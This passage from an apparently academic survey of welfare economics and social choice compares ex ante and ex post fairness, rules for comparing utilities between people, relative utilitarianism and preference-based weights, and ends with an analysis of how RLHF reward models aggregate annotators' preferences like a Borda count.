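Redescribing outcomes may make independence too easy to satisfy. If any difference between two gambles can count as a difference in their outcomes, no pattern of choices violates the axiom. Broome's reply therefore needs to restrict which differences count, and differences in fairness plausibly do. A more technical worry is that expected utility theory requires us to rank gambles over all the outcomes, and some of those gambles are impossible once the outcomes are redescribed. For example, a coin toss can't give Bob a half chance of winning and otherwise leave him with "0 and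 never had a chance", because the toss itself gives him a chance.

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) distinguish two views of why an unrealised chance matters. On the first, equal chances are fair only because they prevent favouritism, so a coin toss adds nothing if everyone already knows that the decision-maker is impartial. On the second, a chance of a benefit is itself something to share equally. Once the chance has come to nothing, it doesn't make the loser's life any better, but the fact that he had it makes the resulting inequality less unfair.

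Even on the second view, the toss may be worse than giving each person 0.45 for certain. The square-root rule gives each outcome of the toss a score of 1, and the certain option a score of 1.34. The fairness of the toss would have to be worth more than 0.34 on that scale for the toss to be better.

### An argument against ex ante Pareto

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that we should sometimes choose a certain outcome over a gamble that gives everyone a higher expected utility. In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, helps them. She can treat both children with one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second gives one child perfect sight (utility 1) and leaves the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65). Each child has an equal chance of perfect sight, so the second medicine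 gives each an expected utility of 0.825. By ex ante Pareto, Teresa should choose the second medicine.

Their argument against doing so has three steps:

1. If Teresa knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, she would rightly choose the first medicine. Raising him from 0.65 to 0.8 matters more than raising Adam from 0.8 to 1.
2. If she knew that Adam would be the unlucky one, she would rightly choose the first medicine for the same reason.
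3. If she knows that she would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, she should rank them that way now. So she should choose the first medicine.

The last step relies on the Principle of Full Information, a form of dominance. The principle is weaker than expected utility theory, so someone who rejects independence may still find it convincing.

The first two steps need a fairly strong aversion to inequality. With these numbers, the square-root rule and the Nash product both rank 1 for one child and 0.65 for the other slightly above 0.8 for each. A small change to the numbers fixes this problem for the argument. If the first medicine gave each child 0.82, both rules would favour it, and each child would still expect slightly more from the second.

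To justify the second medicine, Teresa might tell each child that she did the best she could for him with the information she had, and that a guardian who cared only about him would have made the same choice. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that we want guardians to know what is truly good for a child. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose out, she couldn't justify her choice by saying that Bill's guardian didn't know this. In fact she doesn't know which child will lose out, but she knows that fully informed guardians for the two children would disagree, and that she would side with the unlucky child's guardian.

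The argument doesn't apply if only Adam needs help. Teresa would then choose the second medicine if she knew he would be lucky and the first if she knew he wouldn't, so no option is best in every state. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also make an exception for people acting as someone's agent, such as a doctor who has agreed to do what is best for a patient in expectation.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's real-world example is a 2009 decision by the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advised against routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties. The task force judged that, for each woman, the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have helped some of the women who ended up worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't think doctors should recommend a test that is bad for their patients in expectation. They suggest officials might instead move money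 from other services to make screening more accurate, even if this left every woman slightly worse off in expectation.

### What counts as full information

Perhaps the strongest reply to this argument is an objection to ex post evaluation in general, which Mongin and Pivato credit to Hild, Jeffrey and Risse. An outcome in one description is still a gamble in a more detailed one, so an ex post ranking can keep reversing as we add detail.

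Ann and Bob's choice shows how this can happen. Under the square-root rule applied ex post, 0.45 each scores about 1.34 and the toss scores 1. Suppose we then learn that the 0.45 was an expected value, and that chance will give one of them 0.9 and the other 0. That option now scores about 0.95, so the toss is better. Suppose we also learn that the winner's 1 was an expected value, from an even chance of 2 or 0. The toss now scores about 0.71, so it is worse again. Throughout, each person expects 0.45 from the first option and 0.5 from the toss, so the toss is always better ex ante.

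Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve could reply that we should evaluate complete lives, where there is nothing further to learn. But this weakens their argument about Teresa. The utility of living with poor eyesight depends on how the rest of a child's life goes. In some possible futures, severe impairment keeps Bill away from a fatal accident, and the second medicine turns out better for both children. The first medicine is therefore not best in every state, so the Principle of Full Information doesn't apply. Teresa can still choose the first medicine, but she has to weigh the likely futures against the unlikely ones, which requires more than dominance.

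Ex ante Pareto has a similar problem with descriptions. Adam expects 0.825 from the second medicine, but "the child who will end up with worse sight" is certain to get 0.65. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incomplete until we settle how to pick people out, and considers two ways to complete it. If an option only has to be better for everyone under at least one way of picking them out, the principle turns into a version of utilitarianism. If it has to be better under every way, the principle is more plausible but no longer favours the second medicine, because the child who ends up with worse sight does better with the first. The stricter version also undermines the proof with fruit. Only one of the two tosses guarantees that somebody gets a coconut, so they aren't equally good for "whoever is unlucky".

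### Observers averse to unequal outcomes

A simple ex post rule can override people's interests even when inequality isn't an issue. Suppose a single coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 1 each or 0 each. They will be equally well off however it lands, and each expects 0.5. But the expected sum of the square roots of their utilities is only 1, compared with about 1.34 if each gets 0.45 for certain, so the rule still favours 0.45 each.

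Fleurbaey's rule avoids this. It converts each outcome into the equal level that would be just as good, and then takes the expected value of those levels:

W = expected value of g⁻¹( (g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)) / n )

Here g is a function such as the square root, and g⁻¹ reverses it. The shared coin scores 0.5, giving each person 0.45 scores 0.45, and the original toss scores 0.25. So people may take a risk together, but not one that is sure to leave them very unequal. Mongin and Pivato report that only rules of this general type satisfy dominance while also satisfying Pareto both when there is no risk and when everyone shares the same fate.

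In *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011) derive Fleurbaey's rule from the preferences of an impartial observer. In their 2010 paper, the observer satisfies independence when we vary her chances of being each person and hold the outcome lottery fixed, which leads to ex ante rules. In the 2011 paper, she satisfies independence when we vary the outcome lottery and hold her chances of being each person fixed, but the 2010 condition applies only when the outcome is certain. The same extra axiom makes the first observer care about fair chances and the second averse to unequal outcomes. If there are at least three people and their preferences are varied enough, an observer who satisfies both sets of axioms must be a utilitarian. So she can't avoid choosing between chances and outcomes by giving some weight to each,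 unless she weakens the axioms.

Fleurbaey's rule also violates separability. Suppose Ann can have either 0.45 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 0, and Bob's utility is the same either way. If Bob has 0, the rule ranks the gamble, which is better for Ann, higher by 0.125 to 0.1125. If Bob has 1, it ranks the certain option higher, by about 0.70 to 0.63. Ann must then give up the better prospect because of how well off Bob is, although the choice doesn't affect him.

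Gajdos and Maurin consider combining the two approaches by taking a weighted average of the ex ante and ex post evaluations. With square roots, the toss is as good as 0.5 each ex ante and 0.25 each ex post. With equal weights, it is worth 0.375, which is better than a certain win for Ann, worth 0.25, but worse than 0.45 each. This compromise ranks the first pair as Diamond does and the second as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do, so it violates both independence and ex ante Pareto. It would satisfy ex ante Pareto in this example only if the ex ante evaluation had more than 80 per cent of the weight.

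In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey judge choices that affect who will exist by both a person's final well-being and the well-being that person could expect if they existed.

### Without expected utility

So far, we have assumed that Ann and Bob rank their own prospects by expected utility. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, drop this assumption. They start from a single ranking, the same for everyone, of how good prospects are for a person, and add three conditions related to Pareto and impartiality. They prove that the individual ranking then completely determines the overall ranking. To compare two options, we imagine someone with an equal chance of being in each person's position and ask which option gives that person the better prospect.

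This imagined person has an even chance of 1 or 0 whether a fair toss picks the winner, Ann is certain to win, or a coin toss gives both people 1 or both 0. The three options are therefore equally good, whatever the individual ranking is. As in Harsanyi's theory, neither equal chances nor equal outcomes matter in themselves.

However, the overall ranking doesn't have to be a sum. Suppose we value a prospect by starting with its worst possible utility and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting it. An even chance of 1 or 0 is then worth only 0.25 to a person, so 0.45 each is better for Ann and for Bob as well as better overall, and there is no conflict with Pareto. For three people with certain outcomes, this method gives weights in the proportions 5, 3 and 1 from worst off to best off, like Buchak's. Her kind of priority for the worse off is therefore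 compatible with these conditions, provided that individuals should be equally cautious on their own behalf.

But a conflict with Pareto reappears in other cases. Suppose Bob has 1 whatever happens, and Ann can have 0.3 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 0. The certain option is better for Ann, because it is worth 0.3 to her and the gamble is worth 0.25. For someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob, the certain option is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475. The gamble gives that person a three-quarters chance of 1, worth about 0.56. So the overall ranking places the gamble higher, even though it is worse for Ann and no better for Bob. More generally, McCarthy and colleagues show that, given their conditions, independence for individuals is essentially equivalent to a full version of Pareto, and also to a strong form of separability.

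### What each side gives up

Utilitarians keep both independence and ex ante Pareto, but they must accept that a fair toss is no better than giving Ann the 1 outright, unless the unfairness makes Bob's life worse. They must also accept that a toss with one winner and one loser is as good as a toss where both win or both lose.

People who apply an egalitarian rule ex ante can respect everyone's expected interests, but they must give up independence and sometimes choose an option they are certain to judge worse afterwards. With square roots, for example, they prefer the toss to 0.45 each, although they would judge either result of the toss to be worse than 0.45 each.

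People who apply the rule ex post avoid this, but they must give Ann and Bob 0.45 each even though both would do better, in expectation, to toss the coin, and neither is mistaken about the odds. This conflicts directly with the usual formal statement of individualism. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would reply that individualism should be about people's true interests rather than what seems to be in their interests when information is missing. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico say that ex post evaluation typically means spending more to prevent pandemics and other disasters that pose a small risk to everyone but harm a few people severely. They accept this, and advise policymakers to focus on "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects" (quoted by Mongin and Pivato).

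The conflict is much less severe when people face many small, independent risks. Suppose Ann and Bob face the same choice a hundred times, and the gains add up within each life. Always taking the certain option gives each of them 45. Always tossing gives each of them about 50, and a large gap between them is very unlikely. The square-root rule then favours tossing whether we apply it ex ante or ex post, as long as we apply it to whole lives and not to each toss. The two approaches still conflict over rare choices with high stakes, such as Teresa's.

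## Whether one person's utility can be compared with another's

When we added up utilities for options A (60, 60, 5), B (52, 52, 52), C (50, 50, 60) and D (35, 35, 100), we assumed that a point is worth the same for everyone. Suppose instead that a point for person 3 is worth r points for person 1 or person 2. Which option has the highest sum then depends on r. It is A if r is below about 0.34, B from there to 0.5, C from 0.5 to 0.75, and D above that.

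We can't determine r from people's preferences, because they leave the zero and the unit of each person's utility arbitrary, as we saw with Harsanyi's theorem. So "equal weight" means nothing until we have matched the scales.

### Which comparisons each rule needs

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, classify comparisons by asking which changes to the numbers should leave the overall ranking alone. If we can compare only gains and losses, each person's zero is arbitrary, so we may add a different constant to each person's utilities, but everyone must share a unit. If we can compare only levels, we may apply any increasing function to the numbers, as long as we apply the same one to everyone. If we can't compare anything, we may apply a different increasing function to each person's utilities. d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social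 welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, add further categories, including one for rules that need a fixed zero.

| Rule | What we must compare between people | Changes that leave the ranking the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Gains and losses | Add a separate constant for each person; multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number |
| Leximin | Levels | Apply the same increasing function to everyone |
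| Rank weights | Levels, gains and losses | Add the same constant for everyone; multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number |
| Sum of square roots | Levels, gains and losses, from a shared zero | Multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number |
| Nash product | Only the zero | Multiply each person's utilities by a separate positive number |
| Majority rule, Borda count | Nothing | Apply a separate increasing function to each person |

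The voting rules need the least information, but they can give harsh results. In their survey, d’Aspremont and Gevers imagine three selfish people with equal claims to a cake. In every available division, the first person gets less than a third and the other two split the rest equally. Majority rule and the Borda count both imply that the less the first person gets, the better. They conclude that such methods may suit political decisions, but not judgements about whether an outcome is equitable.

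### What follows from each kind of comparison

Suppose a rule for ranking three or more options works for every possible set of utilities, satisfies Pareto, and ranks any two options using only information about those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that if such a rule uses no comparisons between people's utilities, it must have a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always prevail. The rule therefore violates anonymity.

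Measuring each person's utility with gambles doesn't help. When a rule uses only the utilities of two options, it has just two numbers for each person. By changing the zero and the unit, we can turn those numbers into any other two in the same order, so they show which option the person prefers but not by how much. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proves that there is still a dictator when the options are prospects and everyone ranks them by expected utility.

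Majority rule and the Borda count are not dictatorial, but each violates another condition. If three voters rank three options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so majority rule doesn't produce a ranking. The Borda count does, but its ranking of two options can depend on where voters place other options.

If we can compare gains, the sum is a much better alternative to a dictator. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that it is then the only rule that satisfies Pareto, anonymity and the condition about pairs. Their proof, adapted from the mathematician John Milnor, doesn't involve risk. We can see how the proof works by comparing C (50, 50, 60) with (35, 35, 90), which has the same total.

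1. Both lists already run from lowest to highest. (If they didn't, we could sort them, because the conditions together imply the Principle of Impartiality.)
2. In each position, subtract the smaller number from both lists. We subtract 35, 35 and 60, which leaves (15, 15, 0) and (0, 0, 30). This doesn't change the ranking, because each person's zero is arbitrary.
3. Sort again, to get (0, 15, 15) and (0, 0, 30), and subtract 0, 0 and 15. This leaves (0, 15, 0) and (0, 0, 15), which contain the same levels and so are equally good.

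So C is exactly as good as (35, 35, 90). Option D gives person 3 another 10, so D is better than C by the Pareto principle. The same procedure works for any two options.

A prioritarian will object to the second step, which treats a fall from 50 to 35 as no different from a fall from 15 to 0. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that their assumption about comparisons builds in the sum's indifference to how utility is distributed. The theorem is a good argument for the sum if we can compare gains but not levels, but it gives us no reason to ignore levels if we can compare both.

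If we can compare only levels, we don't know how large anyone's gain is. Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about two options, and Ann is worse off than Bob in both. We can stretch or squeeze parts of the scale without changing the order of the levels, so we can't distinguish a gain of 1 for Ann and a loss of 40 for Bob from a gain of 40 and a loss of 1. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if a rule also satisfies Pareto, anonymity, separability and the condition about pairs, it must either settle every such conflict in favour of the worse-off person or settle every one in favour of the better-off person. If we exclude the rule that always favours the better off, only leximin remains.

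The sum and leximin both satisfy every condition in this second theorem except the one about comparisons. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that we can choose between them by asking which comparisons are easier to make. They think that once we allow any comparisons, it's natural to allow comparisons of both levels and gains, and that collecting less information brings no real saving. But neither theorem applies if we can compare both. Rank weights, for example, then satisfy every condition except separability.

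### What Harsanyi's theorem assumes about comparisons

Harsanyi's premises don't mention comparisons between people, but Mongin shows that independence introduces them. Suppose we mix each of two options, half and half, with the same third option. This halves everyone's utilities and adds a constant to each person's, which is the same for both options but may differ between people. Neither change affects how the sum ranks the two options. Mongin proves that if the overall ranking depends only on people's utilities, requiring it to satisfy independence is equivalent to requiring it to compare people's gains but not their utility levels.

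Some critics therefore call Harsanyi's argument circular. Broome replies that it assumes only that some comparison is possible, because anyone who ranks an option that is better for Ann against one that is better for Bob is already comparing them. The theorem implies that the comparison must be between gains. Mongin largely agrees, but thinks that some of the hidden assumption lies in transitivity and in having any ranking at all. On either account, the theorem rules out some ways of comparing people but does not determine r.

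Arrow suggested comparing levels of utility by asking whether it would be better to be yourself in one situation or someone else in another. Harsanyi thought people would agree on the answer if they could set aside their personal characteristics, because they would all share the same underlying preferences. In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers call this shared preference a "Holy Grail" and warn that fully rational observers can disagree completely about how quickly the value of extra income falls.

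Another approach is to infer the comparisons from an observer's ranking. If an observer is indifferent between a gain for Ann and a gain for Bob, we can infer that the observer treats the two gains as equally valuable. But these are only the observer's comparisons, and we still need a reason to adopt them.

### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism matches people's utility scales by a fixed rule, setting each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, and then adds up the results. Utilities for persons 1 and 2 range from 35 to 60, so B is worth 17/25 = 0.68 to each of them. Person 3's utilities range from 5 to 100, so B is worth 47/95 = 0.49 to person 3.

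| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | **2.00** |
| B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 1.85 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.78 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The choice changes from D to A, and the whole ranking is the reverse of the one the original sum gave. In effect, the rule sets r at 25/95, or about 0.26.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, defend the rule with an axiom about conflicts between two people. They measure how strongly a person prefers one prospect to another by the difference between the prospects' utilities on that person's 0–1 scale, which is a difference in probability. Person 1 finds B as good as a 0.68 chance of A and otherwise D, and C as good as a 0.60 chance of A and otherwise D, so person 1 prefers B to C with a strength of 0.08. The impartiality axiom says that if two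 people have opposite preferences of equal strength about two prospects, and everyone else is indifferent, the prospects are equally good overall.

Their theorem adds this axiom to Harsanyi's premises and assumes that, for each person, there are two prospects that matter to that person and nobody else. The overall ranking must then be the relative utilitarian one. By Harsanyi's theorem, the ranking is a weighted sum of people's 0–1 utilities, so we only have to show that the weights are equal:

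1. Take two prospects that matter only to Ann and two that matter only to Bob. Suppose Ann's preference has a strength of 0.4 and Bob's a strength of 0.2.
2. Replace Ann's better prospect with a coin toss between her better and worse ones. Her preference now also has a strength of 0.2.
3. Compare two further coin tosses. The first is between Ann's improved prospect and Bob's worse one, and the second is between Ann's worse prospect and Bob's better one. Ann prefers the first toss by 0.1, Bob prefers the second by 0.1, and nobody else cares.
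4. By the axiom, the two tosses are equally good overall. So 0.1 times Ann's weight equals 0.1 times Bob's, and their weights are the same.

The result corrects Mongin and d'Aspremont's 1998 claim that we can't derive equal weights without considering what the overall ranking would be if people had different preferences. It doesn't strictly cover our example, because persons 1 and 2 agree about everything and no prospect matters to only one of them.

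The theorem relies heavily on how it measures strength of preference. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this measure is a normative choice, which treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being even if they don't. They quote the economist Lionel Robbins, who said in 1938 that such a postulate rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". They also call their own arguments for the measure contentious. The axiom is hard to reject if the measure is right, so the main question is whether equal shares of different people's ranges deserve equal weight.

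### Shrunken stakes and added options

One objection to relative utilitarianism is that it shrinks intense preferences. Moving from B to A raises persons 1 and 2 by 8 points each and lowers person 3 by 47. On the 0–1 scale, the gains total 0.64 and the loss is 0.49, so the rule ranks A above B. The problem is worst when there are only two options. Everyone who isn't indifferent then has a 1 for one option and a 0 for the other, so the rule becomes majority rule, and two people who want a slightly better view can outvote someone who would lose their home.

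A defender can reply that the objection assumes we know that person 3's 47 points are more than the others' 16. If we can't compare utilities, the rule has no real difference in intensity to shrink. But most of us are confident that losing a home is worse than missing out on a slightly better view, even if we can't say by how much.

Karni and Weymark also reply that differences in people's capacities for well-being shouldn't matter. This has some appeal as a reading of equal concern. Someone who gets twice as much out of everything would not have a stronger claim to resources for that reason. But the two people who want a better view might have the same capacities as the person who would lose their home, and have less at stake in this choice. The rule treats this difference in stakes in the same way as a difference in capacities.

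Arrow raised a different objection, that adding an option everyone considers the worst can change which option comes first. In our example, adding an option that leaves everyone with 0 changes the winner from A to C. The new totals are 2.27 for C, 2.25 for B, 2.17 for D and 2.05 for A, so A falls from first to last among the original four. Adding (20, 20, 50) instead puts B first. Karni and Weymark accept that this sensitivity, which the rule shares with the Borda count, is arguably unsatisfactory.

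In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers suggest limiting the problem by including each person's worst imaginable outcome among the options, even if it can't happen. Adding another bad option then doesn't change the scale. If we also include each person's best imaginable outcome, the scale no longer depends on which options are actually available. This also helps preserve differences in how much people have at stake, because missing out on a better view covers only a tiny part of the range between the worst and best lives a person could have.

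But we then have to decide where each person's range ends. If everyone's best imaginable life is at 100 on the original scale and everyone's worst is at 0, the rule ranks options as the plain sum does, and D comes first. If person 3's range is twice as wide as everyone else's, r is 0.5 and B and C tie for first. Relative utilitarianism can do without information about how people compare only because it stipulates that everyone's best life is 1 and everyone's worst life is 0. That stipulation is hard to justify if an incurable illness limits how good one person's life could ever be.

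The survey also reports a derivation of the rule by the economist Amrita Dhillon. It requires that an option make no difference if some lottery over the remaining options gives each person the same utility as that option does. This requirement is attractive because such an option adds nothing new. But according to Karni and Weymark, other economists have since found a counterexample to one of the results Dhillon used, and it's an open question whether her derivation is correct.

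### Weights from people's concern for one another

In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Mori (2026) proposes using people's preferences about each other to find the weights needed to compare their utilities. When we choose between two charities, or support a policy that helps some people at others' expense, we implicitly compare how much the people affected gain or lose. Mori combines these comparisons into a single set of weights.

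In the model, an option specifies an outcome for each person, such as the school they attend, and people can care about others' outcomes as well as their own. The model assumes that how someone feels about their own outcome doesn't depend on what others get. This lets us split a person's utility into a part about their own outcome and a part about other people's. Mori notes that the assumption may fail for schools, because students often care who their classmates will be.

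The main condition, individual sovereignty, says that if two prospects differ only in one person's own outcome, the overall ranking must follow that person's preference. For example, if a seat belt protects only the passenger who wears it, the overall ranking can't favour making her wear one against her will. In 1970 Sen proposed a much weaker condition, which requires each person's preference to decide the ranking of only one pair of options, and showed that even this can conflict with the Pareto principle.

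Mori proves that if the overall ranking satisfies expected utility theory, sovereignty holds exactly when the ranking follows a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities. Intuitively, we can get from any option to any other by changing one person's outcome at a time, and each step has to follow that person's own preferences. Preferences about other people can then affect the ranking only through the weights.

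To set the weights, Mori assumes that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else, and that when Ann thinks about Bob's life, she ranks its possible outcomes as Bob does. Each person then has a rate at which they would trade Bob's gains for Cait's. The overall rate is the geometric mean of everyone's rates, which for n people is the nth root of their product. If one person counts Bob's gain twice as much as Cait's, and another counts it half as much, the geometric mean is 1. The ordinary average is 1.25 whether we measure Bob's gain relative to Cait's or Cait's relative to Bob's, so each would count for more than the other.

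The geometric mean also solves the problem of arbitrary units. If we double the numbers for Bob's self-regarding utility, everyone's weight on those numbers halves, which halves Bob's overall weight and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Mori shows that with at least three people, only this rule meets three conditions:

- When a choice affects only some people, the ranking depends only on everyone's preferences about those people.
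- If everyone has the same preferences, the overall ranking matches them.
- It doesn't matter who holds which preferences.

Relative utilitarianism fails the first condition. It adjusts each person's scale to fit their whole range of preferences, so how much Ann cares about Cait can affect a choice between Bob and David.

### Losing Pareto

Mori's rule doesn't satisfy Pareto for people's overall preferences, which include their concern for others. The table uses the weights from Mori's example. I added a change that lowers Ann's self-regarding utility by 11 units and raises Bob's and Cait's by 10 each.

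| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Bob | Weight on Cait | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's preferences | 1 | 1 | 1 | −11 + 10 + 10 = 9 |
| Bob's preferences | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | −11 + 10 + 1.25 = 0.25 |
| Cait's preferences | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | −11 + 1.25 + 10 = 0.25 |
| Mori's rule | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −11 + 5 + 5 = −1 |

All three people prefer the change, including Ann, who bears the loss, but Mori's rule ranks it as worse. It seems strange to block a sacrifice that Ann wants to make and everyone else welcomes.

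Whether this violates individualism depends on what utility measures. If utility measures everything people want, the rule overrides a unanimous preference. But if it measures how good an option is for a person, the change is worse for Ann, so ex ante Pareto doesn't imply that the change is better overall. With positive weights on everyone's self-regarding utility, Mori's rule always satisfies Pareto in this second sense.

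### Preferences about other people's lives

Equal concern gives us a reason to leave preferences about other people out of the sum. Suppose we can give a cake to either Bob or Cait, and it would do each of them one unit of good. Bob has no friends, while Cait has ten, who each have a preference worth 0.1 units that she get the cake. If we count those preferences, giving the cake to Cait is worth 2 units and giving it to Bob is worth 1, so Cait's good counts twice as much as Bob's because she is popular. Mori cites versions of this worry about double counting from the economist Paul Milgrom and from Dworkin.

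In Godwin's case, the archbishop's writing improves his readers' own lives, whereas Cait's friends might be no better off if she gets the cake. If another person's fate makes someone's life go worse, as when a parent grieves for a sick child, we should count the grief as part of the parent's outcome.

The best case for including these preferences is that people care deeply about them. In Mori's example, a wealthy person supports higher taxes on the wealthy because she thinks they are fair, and if we count only her lost consumption, we ignore what she values most. But we can take her view seriously without treating the tax as good for her. She can argue and vote for it, and the benefits to poorer people already count through their own utilities.

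According to Mori, the economists Maya Eden and Paolo Piacquadio found in 2026 that if a rule always rises with each person's full utility, including their preferences about others, those preferences determine the rule almost entirely. Individualism would then have little to do with how each person's own life goes.

Using the preferences only to set weights avoids double counting in the sum, but the weights can bring favouritism back. Mori acknowledges that the rule would inherit people's prejudices about race, gender or class, and could give more weight to someone with a large family. The rule ignores who holds an opinion but not whose life it concerns, so if everyone discounts Cait's interests, the rule does too. Mori suggests that courts and constitutions could protect people from this, which would mean relying on a standard of equal concern that doesn't come from the preferences.

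It would help to remove the prejudice and keep the information about how much people gain, but we can't separate the two using preferences alone. Suppose everyone gives a unit of Cait's utility a tenth of the weight of a unit of Bob's. They may care less about Cait, or they may care equally about both and think a unit on her scale is a much smaller benefit. Their preferences are the same in either case, so we need some other way to compare Cait's gains with Bob's to tell which explanation is right.

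## Reward models trained on pooled human comparisons

AI developers have even less information for comparing people's gains. Usually, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer pools many such choices from many annotators to train a reward model, which scores each response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the dominant way of aligning language models with people's preferences.

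Annotators often disagree, but a reward model gives each response only one score. Training the model therefore aggregates the annotators' preferences, even if nobody has chosen a rule for it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point about every training objective of this kind. So we can ask whether pooling satisfies anonymity and ex ante Pareto, as we did with the other rules.

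### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If responses x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), the chance that an annotator chooses x is

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 4.6 gives 99 per cent. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, by minimising

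Loss = −Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the chosen response leads by 2, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If it trails by 2, the comparison adds 2.13.

Suppose 100 annotators compare x with y, and 75 choose x. The loss is lowest when x's reward is about 1.1 higher than y's, because σ(1.1) is about 0.75. This is a reasonable fit if all 100 annotators have the same mild preference and would each pick x three times out of four. But the fit is the same if 75 annotators are certain that x is better and 25 are certain that y is. The formula describes one person whose choices vary, so pooling treats disagreement between people as that person's indecision. Gölz and colleagues call this imaginary person a "mythical" user.

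Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem, because it is equivalent to RLHF in Gölz and colleagues' analysis.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that pooling people who differ amounts to using the Borda count. A short argument explains why. Suppose the developer picks both responses in each comparison independently from the same pool, in which response y has frequency μ(y). At the lowest loss, each response's predicted share of wins equals its actual share:

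Σ μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ μ(y) p(x beats y)

Here p(x beats y) is the share of annotators' choices between x and y that go to x, and both sums run over every y in the pool. The left side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response x, so a response that wins a larger share of its comparisons has a higher score. If annotators make no errors and compare all pairs equally often, the share of wins puts responses in the same order as their Borda points.

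The result holds only if there are enough comparisons for the observed shares to stabilize, the reward model can give each response its own score, and a best fit exists. A best fit exists if each response beats every other at least once. Responses must also be drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues note that the Borda rule is undefined without this condition, and they see no obvious way to extend the result.

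Pooling inherits the Borda count's weaknesses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that it can fail to pick a response that beats every other head-to-head. Suppose three annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by three to two, but Y gets the highest score if the responses appear equally often, because all five annotators prefer it to Z. If Z makes up less than a fifth of the responses being compared, X scores highest instead. A developer could therefore change the winner by generating more responses like Z, without any annotator changing their mind.

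Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain that the rule in effect replaces each person's utility for a response with the share of alternatives they prefer it to. Once a response is near the top of someone's list, how much they want it makes little difference. In one of their examples, low-income students, who are a minority, care a lot about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, and pooled training gives their preference too little weight.

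### A coin toss that scores too well

We can now apply pooling to options A (60, 60, 5), B (52, 52, 52), C (50, 50, 60) and D (35, 35, 100). Suppose these are four responses, the three people make no errors, and they compare every pair equally often. Person 3 ranks the responses in the opposite order to persons 1 and 2, so in every pair the response that those two prefer wins two thirds of the time. Minimising the loss gives these scores, with the average set to 0:

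| Response | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6/9 | 0.53 |
| B | 5/9 | 0.17 |
| C | 4/9 | −0.17 |
| D | 3/9 | −0.53 |

The order matches the Borda count. The scores are also symmetric about zero, and this creates a problem once chance is involved.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected score. A model that produces A half the time and D half the time has an expected score of 0, so reinforcement learning favours it over a model that always produces C, which scores −0.17. But all three people prefer C, which gives them utilities of 50, 50 and 60, to the mix of A and D, which gives them expected utilities of 47.5, 47.5 and 52.5. Pooling therefore violates ex ante Pareto, although it satisfies anonymity here.

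If every response were available, training would lead to A and this choice would never arise. The violation matters when the options are more limited, or when a response has uncertain effects and might lead to either A or D.

Ranking models by expected score satisfies the expected utility axioms, so by Harsanyi's theorem, it respects ex ante Pareto in general only if the scores are a weighted sum of people's utilities. No weights on the three people's utilities produce these four scores, so the ranking can violate ex ante Pareto.

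A better method could not correct the scores using the same labels. If persons 1 and 2 had a utility of 40 in C instead of 50, they would give the same labels, but they would prefer the toss to C.

The developer could ask annotators to compare the toss between A and D with the other options. Adding it as a fifth option gives 8 Borda points to A, 7 each to B and C, and 4 each to D and the toss. C now scores above the toss, as everyone wants, which fixes the violation of one of Harsanyi's premises. But the toss ties with D, which violates another of his premises, independence, because independence ranks the toss above D and below A.

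### Reward models with too few features

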